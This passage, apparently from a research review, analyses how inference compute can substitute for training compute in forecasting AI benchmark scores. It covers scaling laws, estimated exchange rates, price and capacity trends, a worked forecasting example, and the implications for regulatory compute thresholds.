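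In Hex, combining more search with a different balance of data and parameters saved roughly the sum of what each saved alone. Villalobos and Atkinson think this is unusual, because techniques that work the same way interfere with each other. They expect combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of compute when answers are hard to check.

### Matching a larger model's total compute

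*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee et al., 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on 500 MATH problems. The larger model gave one greedy answer per problem. The smaller one used extra inference compute either to revise its own answers repeatedly or to search among partial solutions using a verifier that scores each step.

To make the comparison fair, they held total compute equal, including training. Multiplying the parameters by M while keeping the training data fixed multiplies both training and inference compute by M. If the smaller model gets x times its usual inference compute instead, the totals match when

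6ND + 2NT·x = M(6ND + 2NT)

where D is the number of training tokens and T is the number of tokens the model will generate in use. Solving for x gives

x = M + 3(D/T)(M − 1)

The allowance depends on R = T/D, the ratio of tokens generated to tokens read in training. A model that will answer few questions can use much more compute on each, because the compute saved in training is divided among fewer questions. The table shows the allowance for M = 14 and the three ratios that Snell and colleagues used. The last column gives the exchange rate at which the two models would tie, so the smaller model wins if the true rate is lower.

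| R | Smaller model's inference, as a multiple of its own single answer | As a multiple of the larger model's answer | Break-even exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model solved them. On the easiest problems, extra inference was still the better choice at R = 22, where the smaller model had hardly more compute per question than the larger one. The exchange rate for these problems is therefore close to zero. On medium problems, the smaller model generally did better when R was low. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better, and extra inference barely helped the smaller one.

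Several features of the design favour the smaller model. The larger model gave a single answer, with no verifier. Its training data didn't grow with its size, which is an inefficient way to use 14 times the compute. The researchers also chose the best inference method for each difficulty level. To measure difficulty, they drew 2,048 samples per problem, about eight times the largest allowance in the table, and left these samples out of the totals.

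Choosing the method to suit the difficulty matched ordinary best-of-n with as few as a quarter as many samples (64 instead of 256). A factor of four is 0.6 OOM, so using inference compute more efficiently can move a constant-score curve by half an OOM or more without changing the model.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters, given a well-chosen search method and verifier, beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The larger model has 2.6 OOM more parameters, whereas Villalobos and Atkinson found that repeated sampling alone could replace only about one OOM of training compute when answers are hard to check. But the two models differ in more than size, MATH-500 is easy by current standards, and the best method depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the problem's difficulty.

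Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested this dependence more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*. They generated over 30 billion tokens using eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters on four reasoning datasets. The best method depended on the problem's difficulty, the compute budget and the type of reasoning model, since some models do better with short traces and others with long ones.

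### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score again with the technique.
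3. Estimate the training compute C′ at which a model without the technique would get that second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The paper bases its estimates on published results in which a smaller model with a technique beat a larger one without it, and it reports no new experiments. For example, writing out its reasoning improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K by more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. Both sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, so the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. Most of the paper's estimates are lower bounds because it could only make comparisons with existing models.

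Half of an exchange rate is missing from a compute-equivalent gain, since it doesn't include how much inference the technique uses. Davidson and colleagues estimate that separately. For many techniques, such as training a model to use a calculator or a web browser, they count no extra inference at all. Three of the techniques that do use more are:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference, against the same model without the technique | Inference, against the larger model |
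|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | over 9 | up to 10 times | about the same |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 | 200 times | 7 to 8 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches over attempts | over 10 | about 80 times | unknown |

The last column is calculated from parameter counts, which OpenAI hasn't published for the two models in the LATS comparison. In FLOP, the exchange rate is about 0.6 for the verifier. For chain of thought it is near zero, because the smaller PaLM wrote ten times as many tokens but each took about a ninth as much compute.

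These figures are less impressive than they look, because a compute-equivalent gain also depends on how quickly training compute raises the score. Majority voting added 16.7 points to the largest Minerva's MATH score. Single-answer scores rose about 16 points per tenfold increase in parameters from the smallest Minerva to the middle one, and at that rate the voting gain would be worth about a 12-fold increase in parameters. From the middle PaLM to the largest, scores rose only 4.7 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate the same gain would be worth about a 3,600-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues give a compute-equivalent gain of over 2,000 for voting and technical training together on two mathematics benchmarks. When scale hardly improves a benchmark score, even a small improvement from another source has a large compute-equivalent gain, so a forecaster who multiplied training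 compute by 2,000 to predict results on other benchmarks would greatly overestimate their scores.

They acknowledge that their individual estimates are uncertain and that most techniques help only in some areas, whereas more training helps almost everywhere. They estimated a smaller gain from chain of thought with newer models.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same idea to reasoning models. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA, MATH and a practice version of the AIME. o1's gain came from reinforcement learning as well as longer traces, so the tenfold figure measures their combined effect. It doesn't show that one OOM of inference replaces one of training, even though R1 wrote about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on competition problems. A forecaster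 should add the tenfold gain once, when developers adopt the method, and not again for each further increase in tokens.

### An estimate from recent models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used the benchmark results of many models to try to estimate how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute. He wrote the post on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers had proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a ban would achieve less if developers could easily replace training with inference.

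He grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used on a benchmark, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, he found that models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. He concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson.

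His own numbers give a rate lower than 1.4. Going from 111,300 to 1.6 million tokens is a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A rate of 1.4 would require a factor of 25, or 2.8 million tokens.

It also matters that the rate of 1.16 measures inference in tokens rather than FLOP, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token. In FLOP, the rate falls to about 0.7 if model size grows with the square root of training compute, and to about 0.2 if it grows in proportion to training compute. Real models fit neither pattern well, because developers now train many small models on far more data than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Ruiloba Portilla documents this trend himself and estimates that models shrink by about 40% a year relative to that recommendation. The rate of 1.16 is therefore close to Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate partly by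 coincidence, because they measured inference in FLOP.

The larger problem is that his curves compare different models at different token counts. The ten best models at 100,000 tokens are different from the ten best at a million, and the two groups may differ in developer, training data and release date. Many of the models that use few tokens are not reasoning models, while most of those that use many tokens are. A jump between the groups therefore includes the effect of reinforcement learning as well as the number of tokens.

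Taking the ten best also favours groups with more models. If scores in two groups have the same average and a standard deviation of 10 points, the ten best of 100 models will average about 10 points more than the ten best of 20. If developers have released more models at one level of training compute than at another, the gap between the curves is partly due to the difference in the number of models.

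His comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids most of these problems. OpenAI released both on the same day, and each has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The larger model took nine times as much training compute but uses only 1.4 times as much inference compute per token. At any given number of tokens, the larger model scored higher on every benchmark he examined. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as many points per extra token as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more.

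Ruiloba Portilla finds that larger models gain more per token on hard, long tasks. This implies that inference is a poor substitute for training on those tasks, because the smaller model falls further behind as both models' token budgets rise. Snell and colleagues likewise found that the larger model had the advantage on hard problems. Ruiloba Portilla, however, draws the opposite conclusion from his data, that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks.

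### Laws that include the number of samples

To predict a score at any combination of training and inference, a forecaster needs a formula with both in it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a separate curve to training compute for each number of attempts k:

−ln(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k)/C^α(k)

One study tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. It included snapshots of the models covering five orders of magnitude of training compute.

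On GSM8K, the floor E₀ is about 2 for a single attempt. Since e⁻² is 0.14, the fitted pass rate never rises above 14%, however much training compute the model gets. With about 100 attempts or more, the floor disappears. The exponent α also rises, from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. With 10,000 attempts, a tenfold increase in training compute therefore removes 58% of −ln(pass@k), compared with 24% of the part above the floor for a single attempt. Each kind of compute makes the other more effective here, so the constant-score curves can't be parallel straight lines.

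The 14% ceiling reflects Pythia's training data and methods and isn't a general limit, since PaLM scored 56.5% on GSM8K in 2022 with one answer per problem. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tested how far ahead their formula could predict. To forecast the largest Pythia's score with up to 100 attempts, they needed results from models within about two orders of magnitude of its training compute. For 10,000 attempts, they needed models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Over larger gaps, the fitted constants became unstable. Some of Pythia's coverage also comes from lucky guesses.

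In April 2026, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* put model size, training data and samples into one formula, which it calls the Train-to-Test or T² law:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is now the average of −ln(pass@k) over the problems in a benchmark. The formula for L is the one Hoffmann and colleagues used for loss, with an added term for the number of samples, k. The researchers then choose N, D and k to minimise L within limits on training compute (6ND) and inference compute (2Nk).

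The second limit changes the answer because, for a fixed inference budget, k equals the budget divided by 2N, so doubling the model's size halves the number of samples. A larger model has to improve each sample enough to make up for having fewer. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has no such penalty, so the best model it gives for the same training budget is much larger.

The researchers fitted the law to 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 small ones that they trained for unusually long. Then they compared the best of these 21 with the best conventionally trained model on eight tasks, with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per generated token, summed over all the samples. Four of the results were:

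| Task | Small model, long training | Conventional training |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning (synthetic) | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge (synthetic) | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The smaller model won on all eight tasks. A 37-million-parameter model can draw 27 samples within the inference budget that allows a 901-million-parameter model one sample. The smaller model's training budget covers about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, though the best models then had somewhat less extreme ratios of tokens to parameters.

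Every score in the table is coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any sample is right. On LAMBADA, for example, the small model gets 27 guesses at the missing word. If the answer had to be chosen by majority vote or an imperfect verifier, the benefit of extra samples would level off and the best model would be larger. The researchers also extrapolate the law to 10²⁵ FLOP of training, about 400,000 times the compute of their largest runs, and leave larger tests to future work.

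The two laws also differ in how training and sampling interact. In the T² formula above, extra samples reduce L by the same amount for every model, whereas Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the benefit of training compute changes with the number of attempts. The T² researchers also tried a version that allows such an interaction by modeling how success rates vary between problems. On the long-trained models, its relative error was 8.4%, compared with 2.8% for the simpler formula. It isn't yet clear which version would be more accurate on large models.

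### Spending on training and on use

Developers have another reason to train small models for longer, which has nothing to do with repeated sampling. Sardana and colleagues assume that users will generate a known number of tokens over a model's lifetime, T, and look for the model that reaches a given loss with the least total compute:

minimise 6ND + 2NT

A developer who wants the quality of a conventionally trained 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to generate 2 trillion tokens can use 17% less total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which uses 28% less total compute.

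In this calculation, extra inference means that people ask for more single answers, not that any answer gets better. The T² law and Sardana's formula both recommend smaller models and longer training, but a forecaster can't use lifetime demand to predict a benchmark score.

A developer who expects a model to be heavily used trains it with more compute than its quality requires, so forecasters who fit a curve to such models will underestimate what training compute could achieve. Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but more slowly than formulas fitted at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios predict. The long-trained models that the T² law favours at large scale may therefore be weaker than extrapolation suggests.

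In a post for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil uses the exchange rate to predict how developers will divide their compute. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving users, and one order of magnitude of training compute replaces one of inference compute. The lab can get the same quality by using 10 units on each, which reduces the total from 101 units to 20. Total compute is lowest when the two amounts are equal.

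If one OOM of training compute replaces α OOM of inference compute, total compute is lowest when training gets a share of α/(1 + α). That share is 50% at a rate of 1, 59% at 1.45, and 67% at 2. Training and inference therefore get similar amounts of compute under any of these estimates, and one would get more than ten times as much as the other only if the rate were below 0.1 or above 10. As a rough check, Erdil cites Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model took around 10 trillion tokens, each using three times as much compute as a generated token, which suggests that the two totals were similar.

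The argument fails if developers reach the end of the curve, where extra training no longer reduces the inference compute needed. Erdil says this is the most likely way for the argument to be wrong. The argument is also about total spending across all users, so even if it is correct, a forecaster can't use it to predict how much compute an evaluator will allow for one question.

### Which rates a forecaster can use

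The estimates are good enough to correct a forecast roughly, provided the forecaster chooses the rate for the task. These seem the most defensible, with inference measured in FLOP:

| Task and method | OOM of inference per OOM of training | Training compute replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics the model can often solve, with a trained verifier | under 1 | about 1 OOM |
| Mathematics of moderate difficulty, with majority voting | about 2 | about 1 OOM |
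| Programs, with ten submissions allowed | 1.45 | 1 OOM |
| Programs or proofs a computer can check, with unlimited attempts | about 2 | 2 to 3 OOM |
| Problems the model almost never solves, or facts it never learned | no useful exchange | none |

The figure for majority voting comes from the smallest Minerva model, which used 256 votes per problem to nearly match the middle-sized one. For other language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. For tasks that break down into steps, they suggest that two to three can replace about two. These estimates are judgements from 2023, before reasoning models, and no one seems to have tested them properly since.

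The limit in the last column matters as much as the rate. Suppose evaluators use a hundred times more inference compute on a programming benchmark that allows ten submissions. At a rate of 1.45 OOM of inference per OOM of training, this two-OOM increase would replace 1.4 OOM of training compute, but the limit is one OOM, so the forecaster should add only one. On a test of obscure facts, the same increase replaces no training compute.

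The amount of training compute that inference compute can replace differs between tasks, because the two don't contribute to every score in the same proportion. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, a tenfold increase in inference budget added 12 points on FrontierMath and 0.1 on HealthBench. Unless training compute also helps about a hundred times less on HealthBench, inference compute replaces much less of it there than on FrontierMath.

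The rate would also vary within one benchmark if newer models gain more from a larger budget, as AISI found on cybersecurity tasks. Adding a term for this to the straight-line formula gives

S = a + b log₁₀ C + g log₁₀ B + h (log₁₀ C)(log₁₀ B)

and the exchange rate becomes (b + h log₁₀ B)/(g + h log₁₀ C). With h above zero, the rate falls as training compute grows and rises as the inference budget grows. An estimate made with small models and large budgets will then be too high for large models and small budgets, even if the formula fits perfectly.

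A forecaster with access to the models can measure the rate instead of taking it from other work. This requires at least two models of different sizes from the same family, tested on the same benchmark at several inference budgets, with the same rule for choosing the final answer. The rate at a given score is the difference in inference FLOP divided by the difference in training FLOP, both in orders of magnitude. The gpt-oss models would be suitable if the smaller one at high effort scores at least as high as the larger one at low effort, since their training compute differs ninefold and each has three effort settings.

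## Forecasts that include the inference budget

Measures of AI capability began rising faster in 2024, even though the training compute of the best models grew more slowly than before. Forecasts based only on training compute would have predicted a slowdown. Including the inference budget would probably have reduced their errors, but reinforcement learning and better algorithms also contributed to the faster progress.

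### The test since 2024

Epoch AI tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The method assumes nothing about how capability changes with time or training compute, so the index can be used to test forecasts that make such assumptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150.

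Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% probability.

OpenAI's models give the clearest comparison between index scores and training compute. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the index, GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, and GPT-5, released just over five months later, scores 150.0. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although the exact amounts are uncertain.

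GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and scored 11.4 points more. On that trend, the next 12.8 points would have taken about 13 times GPT-4.5's compute. A forecaster who knew GPT-5's training compute exactly would have predicted a score below 137. Even this trend overstates the effect of training compute, because algorithms also improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

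The error arose even though pretraining compute was still raising benchmark scores at the expected rate. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted benchmark scores to the pretraining compute of eight Llama 3 models. Meta released them within eight months, so its algorithms had little time to improve. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to raise scores further.

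GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI instead concentrated on post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. It estimates that the reasoning techniques introduced around September 2024 gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

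In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the new techniques matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the old ones. The whole run costs about a ninth as much. These figures leave out experiments, and OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5.

Developers can't keep improving models with so little extra compute for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it would then double the run's total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

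Earlier forecasts based on parameter count failed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion. Erdil (2024) reported in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that later leading models were about an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4.

Inference compute clearly contributed to the faster progress, since much of the new post-training taught models to use longer traces, but its share is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted these three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But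 larger inference budgets, more reinforcement learning and reasoning traces all arrived within a few months of each other, so the analysis can't separate their effects.

The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. These limits may have prevented models from benefiting from more inference compute. Developers may also have done little reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind. The data cover only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers.

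The timing also suggests that something besides long reasoning traces contributed. The ECI trend changed in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Between early April and late May, the best score rose from 127.3 to 132.3, and none of the record-holders (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) was a reasoning model. But the uncertainty in these scores is larger than the increase, so the date of the change is approximate.

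### Scores reported with their cost

A forecast of a benchmark score has to state the inference budget, because a model's score can change with the budget. FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, has 68 problems. With a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. It reportedly solved five across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One attempt at every problem under the $300 limit would cost at most $20,400, less than a tenth of that total.

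The model's score is therefore 3% or 7%. Both scores correspond to the same amount of training compute, and a forecast of 5% would be too high for one and too low for the other.

Costs can also fall sharply once developers have better models. The o3 run that cost an estimated $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle in December 2024 scored 88%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98% on the same set, now called ARC-AGI-1, at $0.52 per puzzle. That is nearly 6,000 times less than the o3 run and about a sixth of the cost of having a person solve a puzzle. The fall is unusually large, perhaps because developers had worked on these puzzles for years.

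In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used a large collection of benchmark prices and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They also found that the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. They recommend that evaluators publish the price of a benchmark run with the score.

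### Prices and inference capacity

A forecaster who starts from a budget in dollars has to work out how much inference compute it will buy. The price of reaching a fixed score is the wrong figure to use, because it also falls when better models need fewer tokens. Gundlach and colleagues separated some of the causes of falling prices by considering only open models, to control for competition between sellers, and dividing the remaining price decline by the fall in hardware prices. This left about a threefold improvement a year from better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figures for GPQA Diamond, with hardware contributing about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms 3.22-fold (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75).

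Epoch AI has reported much faster price declines, from 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. But it later wrote that its earlier price data were poor evidence on this question. The data didn't account for reasoning models, and developers may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks or trained them on test questions.

Even the price per token depends on how the model is used. To generate each token, a server has to read the model's weights from memory. It can share that work among hundreds of users, but it also has to read a separate record of each user's earlier text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at about 20 billion tokens per second if each request has 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the estimate falls to 500 million.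 An AI agent working through a long project therefore gets far fewer tokens from the same hardware than a chatbot answering short questions.

Inference capacity is growing quickly, but demand seems to be growing faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google and other providers was growing about tenfold a year. It expected that, if this continued, the price of tokens from large models would rise and many users would switch to smaller models. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models.

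More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The new measure of agentic capacity also counts memory and the connections between chips, which presumably improved faster than computing speed. A forecaster who used FLOP alone would have underestimated the growth in capacity for agentic work.

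Capacity matters much more for everyday use than for benchmark records, since even an expensive benchmark run takes a tiny share of the world's chips. If capacity grows 4.6-fold in a year and people ask twice as many questions, the average inference compute per question can grow only 2.3-fold. Evaluators can raise their budgets much faster, so record scores may move further ahead of what most users get.

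### A worked example

The simplest forecast with two inputs estimates the growth of training compute and of inference compute separately, then adds them with an exchange rate. Davidson's simulation already allowed one to replace the other, but a benchmark forecast needs much less machinery:

S = S₀ + b × [c + min(i/r, m)]

S₀ is the current score, and b is the number of points that each order of magnitude of training compute adds. The growth in training compute is c, and the growth in inference compute per question is i, both in orders of magnitude. The exchange rate is r, and m is the most training compute that inference can replace. The growth in inference compute comes from two further estimates:

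i = growth in spending per question − growth in price per token

This second formula assumes that the number of active parameters stays the same, so tokens and FLOP grow together. If the model gets larger, each token takes more compute and costs more, and the forecaster has to include both changes.

The forecaster also has to name a metric, because a high score on a capability index doesn't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises a November 2026 test of six models on the organisation's own work. None met its standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores.

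In this example, a system currently solves 40% of programming problems within ten submissions, chosen without access to the grading tests. It spends an average of $1 per problem, including failed attempts. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 percentage points to the share solved. The 40%, $1 and 10-point figures are invented. The exchange rate is 1.45, with a limit of one order of magnitude of training compute, as in the AlphaCode results.

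Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The example uses these rates and assumes that the price per token falls in line with the cost of chips. It also assumes that spending per problem triples each year, the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for leading models.

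| Input | Change each year | Change over two years (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 times higher | +1.40 |
| Spending per problem | 3 times higher | +0.95 |
| Price per token | 1.49 times lower | −0.35 |
| Inference compute per problem | 4.5 times higher | +1.30 |

After two years, the system spends $9 per problem and uses 20 times as much inference compute as before. That increase is 1.30 orders of magnitude, which is worth 1.30 / 1.45 = 0.90 orders of magnitude of training compute. The forecast is 40 + 10 × (1.40 + 0.90), or 63%, compared with 54% from training compute alone. A forecaster who left out inference would expect the system to reach 63% after 3.3 years instead of two.

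Changing one assumption at a time shows which estimates matter most:

| Changed assumption | Points from training | Points from inference | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 9.0 | 63% |
| Each OOM of training compute adds 5 points | 7.0 | 4.5 | 51% |
| Each OOM of training compute adds 15 points | 21.0 | 13.5 | 74% |
| Training compute doesn't grow | 0 | 9.0 | 49% |
| Spending per problem doesn't grow | 14.0 | 2.4 | 56% |
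| Spending per problem grows 18-fold a year | 14.0 | 10.0 | 64% |
| Exchange rate of 1 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 64% |
| Exchange rate of 2 | 14.0 | 6.5 | 60% |
| Inference can't replace training | 14.0 | 0 | 54% |

The forecast depends most on the points gained per order of magnitude of training compute, and the exchange rate matters little here. The gain from inference reaches its limit of ten points if the rate is 1 or if spending grows very fast. Without that limit, 18-fold annual growth in spending would bring the forecast to 74%, so a forecaster who expects large budgets should put more effort into estimating the limit than the rate.

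Better algorithms need a separate term, which the example sets to zero. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that its estimate of algorithmic progress from inference prices is close to the rate for pretraining. The two may largely measure the same improvement, so including both could count it twice. If algorithms make training compute 3.22 times as effective each year, they add 10 points over two years, slightly more than inference does. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 17 points, a range wider than the whole contribution from inference.

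A forecaster who used the price of reaching a fixed score instead of the price per token would also count model improvements twice. If they assumed that tokens became ten times cheaper each year, inference compute per problem would appear to grow 900-fold in two years, rather than the true 20-fold in the example. Much of that apparent growth would reflect better models, which the forecast already includes through training compute and algorithms.

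Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Ord, offers a shorter version of the calculation, which adds 0.7 times the orders of magnitude of inference compute to those of pretraining. This version has no limit, and its exchange rate of 1.43 is almost the same as in the example.

Laws that regulate AI models above a training compute threshold also rely on training compute as a guide to capability. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10²⁶. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, that performs like one trained with about 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute. He acknowledges that many techniques stop helping well before that point, and the measured limits suggest such a large substitution is realistic only when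 a computer can check the answers. A regulator could include inference compute in the threshold, but would then be regulating how people use a model as well as the model itself. Ord also suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from large inference budgets, though this would make the rule more complicated.

### Extrapolating scores over time

Many forecasters avoid these estimates by plotting scores or task horizons against the date. This works even when developers keep their training compute secret, as they often do. The trend includes the combined effect of training, inference, data and algorithms, however much each contributes.

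Extrapolating ECI scores over time works only while the combined effect of the factors behind them stays steady. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Extrapolating from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 at the earlier rate of 8 points a year gives about 138 for August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150. This 12-point error is about as large as the error from using GPT-4.5 and training compute, so a forecaster wouldn't have avoided the effect of the 2024 change by leaving out compute.

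The same problem could now produce forecasts that are too high. Many of the ECI scores for reasoning models come from settings that allow a lot of reasoning, so the 14 points a year include the effect of any growth in inference budgets. In the worked example, the score rises by 11.5 points a year for two years. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 86% after four years. But inference reaches its limit early in the third year, and after that only training compute raises the score, so the two-input forecast is 78%.

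The growth would slow sooner if evaluators stopped raising their budgets. Cheaper tokens would still add about a point a year until inference reached its limit, compared with 4.5 points a year when spending was tripling. A forecaster using a trend over time can check whether budgets have been rising by plotting the inference cost of each record score alongside the score. If costs have grown steeply, the forecaster needs a reason to expect them to keep growing.

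Rising cost is harder to interpret for task horizons. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a model may use more compute because it is completing larger tasks. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that takes a person ten times as long, its cost relative to a person hasn't changed. Redwood Research argues that most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable growth in inference.

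According to Redwood Research, models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and this share hasn't risen as models have improved. If human work costs $50 an hour, a model would cost $15 for a ten-hour task and $150 for a hundred-hour task. A fixed limit of $20 per task would be enough for the ten-hour task but probably not for the hundred-hour one. A forecast of task horizons should therefore set the budget as a share of human cost, or at least let it grow with the length of the task.

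The 3% figure makes AI look somewhat cheaper than it is. If half of all attempts fail, the average cost per completed task doubles, even if noticing the failures costs nothing. Checking a hundred-hour piece of work could take a person much longer than a few minutes. AISI's cybersecurity tests also showed that the measured horizon depends heavily on the token limit, so the budget matters even when the average cost is low.

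### How long the gains can last

Ord argues that gains from inference are limited and take a lot of compute. In the Forethought essay, he compares how a tenfold increase in inference or in training compute changes the total compute a model uses over its lifetime. When most of that total goes to answering users, ten times as much inference per question raises it nearly tenfold. Ten times as much training compute raises it only about threefold, because the larger model has about three times as many parameters and so takes about three times as much compute to run.

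This comparison assumes that every user gets the larger inference budget, but a developer can give 1,000 times the usual compute to a hard mathematics problem and the normal amount to everything else. Ord sees this as an advantage of increasing inference compute, since a larger model takes more compute to answer even the easiest question.

He also points out that a new model can do less work if each task takes more inference compute. With 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If each needed 100 times as much inference compute per task, they would complete only as many tasks as 0.3 to 1.7 million agents using the usual amount. The first AI systems able to match people at a job might therefore have little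 immediate economic effect.

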